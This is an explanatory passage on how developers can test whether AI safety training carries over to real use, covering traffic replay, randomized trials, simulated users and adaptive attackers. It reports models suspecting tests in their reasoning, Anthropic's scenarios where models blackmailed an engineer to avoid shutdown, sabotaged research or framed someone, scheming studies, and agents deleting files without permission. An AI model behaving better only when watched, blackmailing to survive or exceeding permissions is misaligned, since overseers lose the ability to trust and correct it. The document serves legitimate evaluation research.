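OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the latest of these tests, which replayed 54,218 Codex tasks. Astra acted in a seriously objectionable way in 34 of them, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the possibility of a test came up in Astra's chain of thought in 9.6% of the replayed runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. In earlier ChatGPT replays with GPT-5.2, such remarks were no more common than in real use.

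If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, part of its improvement is an artefact. OpenAI therefore compared the models only on tasks where neither had voiced suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Voiced suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI treats these figures as evidence about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside users, whose work differs.

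### How large a step the test covered

OpenAI checked its ChatGPT forecasts only on upgrades within one series of models, released over about seven months. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show robustness to a step-change in a model's *affordances*, meaning what it can do and what it has access to, including tools. They also expect new applications, outside tools and world events to change the mix of conversations, and describe each forecast as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

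To catch rarer failures, a developer could replay more conversations, or sample the risky ones more heavily and correct for that afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that neither would be enough to catch a new kind of harm that the old prefixes don't bring out.

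## What different tests can show about transfer across versions

When a company says that safety training made its new agent behave better in real use, it could mean two things, and either can be true without the other. The first is that people now meet fewer failures than before, which compares the old model on the old traffic with the new model on the new traffic. The second is that the new agent fails less on today's work than the old agent would have, which compares both models on the new traffic.

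The company needs more evidence to credit the safety training with an improvement. A new version usually differs from the old one in its abilities and its product too, so the company also needs to test a copy of the new model that did not receive the safety training.

| Evidence | What it measures | How it tends to err | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production rates before and after release | Each model on its own traffic | Either way, because the work changes too | Low, but available only after release |
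| Replay of the predecessor's traffic | Both models on old traffic | Misses failures on new work and new attacks | Mostly computing time |
| Time-delayed test set | Both models on recent old traffic | Like replay, with less drift and memorisation | A fresh sample for each release |
| Set of the predecessor's failures | Both models on a small, unusual part of old traffic | Usually flatters the new model | Very low |
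| Replay in both directions | All four cells | Makes the models look too similar | Keeping the old model available |
| Reweighted old data | An estimate of the new model on new traffic | Fails where new tasks have no old counterpart | Very low |
| Random assignment of users | Each model on its own traffic, in the same weeks | Misses slow changes and understates attacks | Two live versions for months |
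| Adapting attackers | Each model on attacks made for it | Overstates ordinary risk | Skilled staff or a lot of computing |
| Simulated users | An imitation of the new model on new traffic | Usually makes agents look too successful | Moderate, plus checks against real people |

### Rates before and after release

A company that monitors its products can compare the failure rate of each version on the traffic that version received. This is direct evidence about whether users encounter failures less often, but weak evidence about why. In the earlier example with short and long tasks, the rate rose although the new agent was safer on both kinds of task. The rate can also fall without the model becoming safer, if a release attracts beginners with easy requests.

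The rates of hateful content from ChatGPT's Thinking models show how hard such figures are to interpret. Williams and colleagues report 38.0 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. The rate more than halved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2's training may explain only part of that fall. In OpenAI's replays, GPT-5.2's rate was only about a quarter lower than GPT-5.1's (27.6 compared with 37.9). The rest of the fall may have come from changes in traffic, or from differences between the replay software and the real product.

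### Replaying traffic in one direction and in both

Replay holds the requests fixed, so it better isolates the effect of the model, and a developer can finish it before release. But it leaves out whatever people never asked of the old model. OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts suggest that this omission can be fairly small when two versions are similar.

A time-delayed test set replays only recent requests, and a developer can check how much the date matters by comparing failure rates from different months. Suppose training ends in May, and the new model fails on 0.20% of the old model's requests from March and 0.26% of those from June. Memorisation, the season and what people learned about the old model could all contribute to the difference, but people's response to the new model could not, since nobody had used it yet. A developer who sees the rate change this much in three months shouldn't claim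 to forecast the next three months more precisely than that.

After release, the developer can also run the old model on the new traffic, the last of the four combinations of model and traffic. Comparing its results with the new model's shows whether the new model is better at the work people now bring.

The earlier replies in each prefix affect this comparison, as they can an ordinary replay. On old traffic, the new agent starts from the old agent's mistakes, so its measured failure rate is too high. On new traffic, if the new agent began by making a backup, the old agent continues from a situation that is already safe, so its measured failure rate is too low. When the new model is better, both errors make the two look more alike than they are. Using only the first message of each conversation avoids this but misses failures that appear later.

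Reweighting takalmost no extra work, but it can make an estimate from a large sample only as precise as one from a much smaller sample. Statisticians measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier example, where 5 of 10,000 old conversations each needed a weight of 200, the effective sample size is about 480, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 480 conversations drawn from the new mix. Developers should report this number alongside any reweighted rate they publish.

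### Test sets made from past failures

Companies often build tests from conversations in which an earlier model failed. Suppose a model fails on each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time, at random. A developer runs every prompt once, finds about 100 failures and keeps those prompts as a test. When the developer runs the same model on the test, it fails on about 10 of them. Because the model failed on all of these prompts the first time, this looks like a 90% improvement. A successor that was no better would get about the same score, and the developer might credit the successor's safety training for the apparent improvement.

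This is *regression to the mean*, and its size depends on how consistently the same prompts fail. If 50 prompts always made the model fail and another 500 did so 10% of the time, the first run would again produce about 100 failures. Rerunning those 100 failed prompts would produce about 55 failures, an apparent improvement of 45%.

The developer can avoid the error by running both models on the chosen prompts several times and ignoring the run used to choose them. In the first example, both models would then fail about 10% of the time, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

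Rerunning the old model's failures doesn't reveal new kinds of failure, though. Suppose the old model always fails on 100 of the 1,000 prompts and never on the rest, while the new model always fails on a different 100. The failure rate on a test built from the old model's failures falls from 100% to zero, even though both models fail equally often overall. The developer can discover this only by also testing prompts that the old model handled well.

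OpenAI compares models on the same Challenging Prompts, which avoids the false 90% improvement, but the results can still differ a lot from real use. On the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 never failed, but in real use the failure rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. On the prompts about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 failed more often than GPT-5 (4.1% compared with 1.8%), even though its failure rate in real use was 44% lower.

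A set of past failures is still worth keeping because it is cheap and shows whether a known fault has returned.

### Assigning users to versions at random

If a company randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one over the same weeks, seasons and news affect both groups alike. The trial then compares each version on the requests people make when using it. The company can also run each group's requests through the other version, as the researchers did in the experiment with image models. This gives results for all four combinations of version and requests from a single period.

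The company has to assign users, not single requests, to each version, because people choose tasks based on their overall experience with a product. If each request went to a random version, nobody could learn what the new version does well, and both versions would receive the same mix of work. In the earlier example, long tasks made up 10% of the old agent's work and 40% of the new agent's. If random assignment of requests led to a 25% share for both, the old agent would fail on 0.65% of tasks and the new one on 0.325%, so failures would appear to halve. If the company assigned users instead, it would see the failure rate rise from 0.38% to 0.46%. Assigning requests would compare the models fairly on equal work, but it would poorly predict what happens after release.

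Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, assigned a model version to each conversation in trials with about 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Most people contributed only one session, and each comparison ran for two to three weeks, so the trials could not show how people adapt over months. Within conversations, however, people sent 32% fewer messages with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, and there were 16% fewer code pushes (uploads of finished changes). The researchers think people were giving up sooner with GPT-5, because they also rated it lower, although only about 5% of sessions were rated. GPT-5 had done better on six of seven benchmarks, but most of those don't involve users, so they can't measure whether people give up.

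A trial also has to last longer than users take to adapt. Developers in Cursor's study took 4 to 6 weeks to bring harder work to better models, so a two-week trial would mostly measure old habits. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes how short experiments at Microsoft could mislead. They could overestimate a lasting change when users' desire to try new technology fades with time (*novelty*), or underestimate it when engagement grows as people adopt the technology (*primacy*).

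Google measured such learning in its search advertising by keeping two fixed groups of users on different versions, typically for about three months, and then giving both groups the same version (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). Any remaining difference in behaviour had to come from what people had learned before. A developer could likewise move everyone to the new agent at the end of a trial. If people who had used it for three months gave it longer tasks than people who had just received it, the difference would be response shift.

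Google added a third group to track the learning as it happened. Each day, it gave the new version to a fresh random sample of the people who normally had the old one. This group differed from the long-term group only in experience, since both used the same version on the same day. For an agent, this design would measure two of the four cells in live use. The daily group would show how well the new model handles requests from people used to the old one, and the long-term group would show how well it handles requests from people used to the new one. The difference between the two results is roughly the error that response shift would cause in an otherwise perfect replay.

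Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked affected how willing they were to click later ones. Partly because of the long-term effects it measured with this method, Google halved the amount of advertising in its mobile search.

### How one group's version can affect the other group

Random assignment works only if one group's version does not affect the other group, but in shared products it often does. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains how this happens in recommendation systems. When a company trains both algorithms on data from both groups, people who use one algorithm influence what the other recommends. Researchers call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. With agents, it could arise when a company retrains a jailbreak detector on everyone's traffic. The groups could also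 affect each other when two colleagues in different groups have agents that edit the same code and read each other's notes.

One remedy is to assign whole clusters of connected users to the same version. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) documents the bias in a large field experiment and gives a preliminary evaluation of this remedy. For agents, each cluster could be a company. But colleagues tend to behave alike, so each additional user from the same company adds less information than an unconnected user would. With 50 users per company and a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues, the standard correction divides the number of users by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. A trial with 10,000 users is then about as informative as one with 1,700 unconnected users.

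Clusters don't confine attackers to one version, because attackers can open several accounts and use whichever has the weaker version. They can also post an attack that works on one version where users of the other will copy it. Someone who hides instructions on a web page isn't in either group but can reach the agents of both. Google's trials had a similar limit, since assigning users at random could not show how advertisers would react. If only 5% of people have the new agent, few attackers will design attacks for it, and it will look safer in the trial than it will be after a full release.

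Random assignment also requires the company to run two versions for months and may require it to withhold a model that it believes is safer. People may hold back some of their work from the study, as METR's programmers did. Detecting changes in rare failures requires large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 failures per 100,000 replies, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 235,000 independent replies.

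### Testing with attackers who adapt

Trials and old logs both understate attacks on a new version, so a developer has to pay people or run software to attack it. To compare versions, the testers need to put the same effort into attacking each one and design attacks specifically for it.

The testers' success rates overestimate average risk because few attackers have the same skill or budget, but a more patient attacker could still do better.

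### How closely simulated users match real ones

A developer can see reactions to a new model before any real person uses it by having another language model play the user. Some benchmarks already do this. In τ-bench, a simulated customer receives a written goal, such as returning an order, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the customer's role in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. It looked better with most general-purpose simulators than with people. These simulators tended to give more information at once and blamed the agent less. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from a simulator based on GPT-4o. In a small follow-up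 test, the researchers wrote instructions to make one simulator more realistic. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell.

An accurate average can hide large errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With people in the United States, the average was similar, at 45.2%. But with people the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Regression to the mean probably explains some of the difference on the tasks it had always failed, because the researchers picked them after five failures in five runs, but it can't easily explain the difference on the 60% tasks.

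The choice of simulator also affects an agent's score. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who updated the simulator between testing two versions of an agent could mistake such a rise for an improvement in the agent.

A comparison between two versions can still be fair if the simulator is too easy on both by the same amount. This requires simulated users to change their behaviour as real people do when the model changes. Huang (2026) tested this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, using WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed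 back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time when a judge considered the assistant correct and 49% when the judge considered it wrong. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time. Luna would therefore push back much less against a successor that made fewer mistakes, but real users would push back only a little less.

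Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to challenges much more like people, although they pushed back far too often overall. A simulator can therefore misjudge how often people object but still roughly match how much a challenge raises that rate. The evidence is limited because language models did the labelling, and with one alternative judge the difference between Luna and real users almost disappeared.

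Existing quality checks can also miss serious faults in a simulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults, such as telling simulated users to approve broken work. Three earlier sets of checks each detected only five or six. None detected when simulated users favoured a particular agent, even though this changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own checks detected all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults.

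The main problem with using simulated users to predict response shift is that they don't choose their goals, and better checks would not solve it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated customer ends a conversation only when the agent has satisfied its goal, so it can't decide that it no longer wants the purchase. It also wouldn't decide to try a database migration after a colleague said the new agent could handle one. Simulated users can help predict follow-up messages, but the developer still has to supply the new mix of tasks.

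### Two studies of safety training for agents

Anthropic found in 2025 that AI models placed in fictional ethical dilemmas sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how the company trained Claude not to do this. They tested copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

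| Extra training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

For the three sets of similar scenarios, the test items were new but of a kind the model had trained on. The advice data is a much stricter test of transfer, because Claude was trained to advise users facing a dilemma but was tested on how it acted when it faced one itself.

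Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that looked for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the test, while Claude Opus 4.5 had not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

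This is good evidence that some safety training carries over to different kinds of test. The researchers trained copies of one model on different data, so they could attribute the change to the data, which they couldn't have done by comparing two released versions. They also tried many datasets and used the scenarios to choose between them, so the best scores look somewhat better than they should. This selection could explain a small difference between two datasets, but it could hardly explain a fall from 22% to 1%.

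Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but the published results come from constructed scenarios and audits, not live traffic, so the study fills none of the four cells. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of 0% in their tests does not guarantee safety in every situation. To test transfer to real use, Anthropic could replay past agent runs through two copies of a model, one trained with the advice data and one without, then repeat the comparison on the released model's own traffic.

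The original failure may be an example of use changing faster than safety training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety data was chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents.

The other study is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. It concerns training against *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A further difficulty with its test scenarios is that a model can recognise one as a test even if it has never seen it before.

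When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it almost always recognised the conventional tests, which included these scenarios. In 26.8% of about 10,000 runs, the model had already written in its chain of thought that this might be a test of its alignment, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. A low rate of scheming in such scenarios could mean that training worked, that the model behaves well when it suspects a test, or both.

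These scenarios are also constructed, so they don't measure how a trained model behaves in the work people choose to give it. A model would be less likely to recognise a replay of a real agent run as a test, but such replays would seldom give it an opportunity to scheme. A developer therefore needs constructed scenarios to find out whether a model would scheme, and real traffic to find out how it behaves when nothing suggests a test.

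### What a careful transfer claim should state

A developer who says that safety training carries over to real use should publish enough for readers to judge which of these errors could affect the result:

- the version whose traffic supplied the test, and whether the sample was random or consisted of past failures
- the dates of the traffic, the end of training and the release
- the product settings in the test, including the system prompt, tools, permissions and reasoning effort, and any differences from the released product
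- how much of the new use resembles the old, for example the share of requests from early users that have a close match in the old log
- a forecast with a range and a date, which the developer checks after release with the same graders

As an example with invented numbers, a company might report that it replayed 300,000 randomly chosen requests made to version 4 from 1 to 28 May, using the product it would release in July. Version 5 deleted files without permission in 12 of every 100,000 cases, compared with 25 for version 4 and 21 for a copy of version 5 without the new safety training. About 8% of requests from early users had no close match in the May sample, so the company makes no forecast for those. For the rest, it expects between 8 and 20 cases per 100,000 in the seventh and eighth weeks after release, when users will have had time to change what they ask for.

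The safety training therefore accounts for 9 of the 13 cases by which the failure rate fell on old work. The result does not cover 8% of the early users' requests. If the rate on the remaining work turns out to be 40, the company can run both versions and the untrained copy on the new traffic to see whether the training still reduces failures there.
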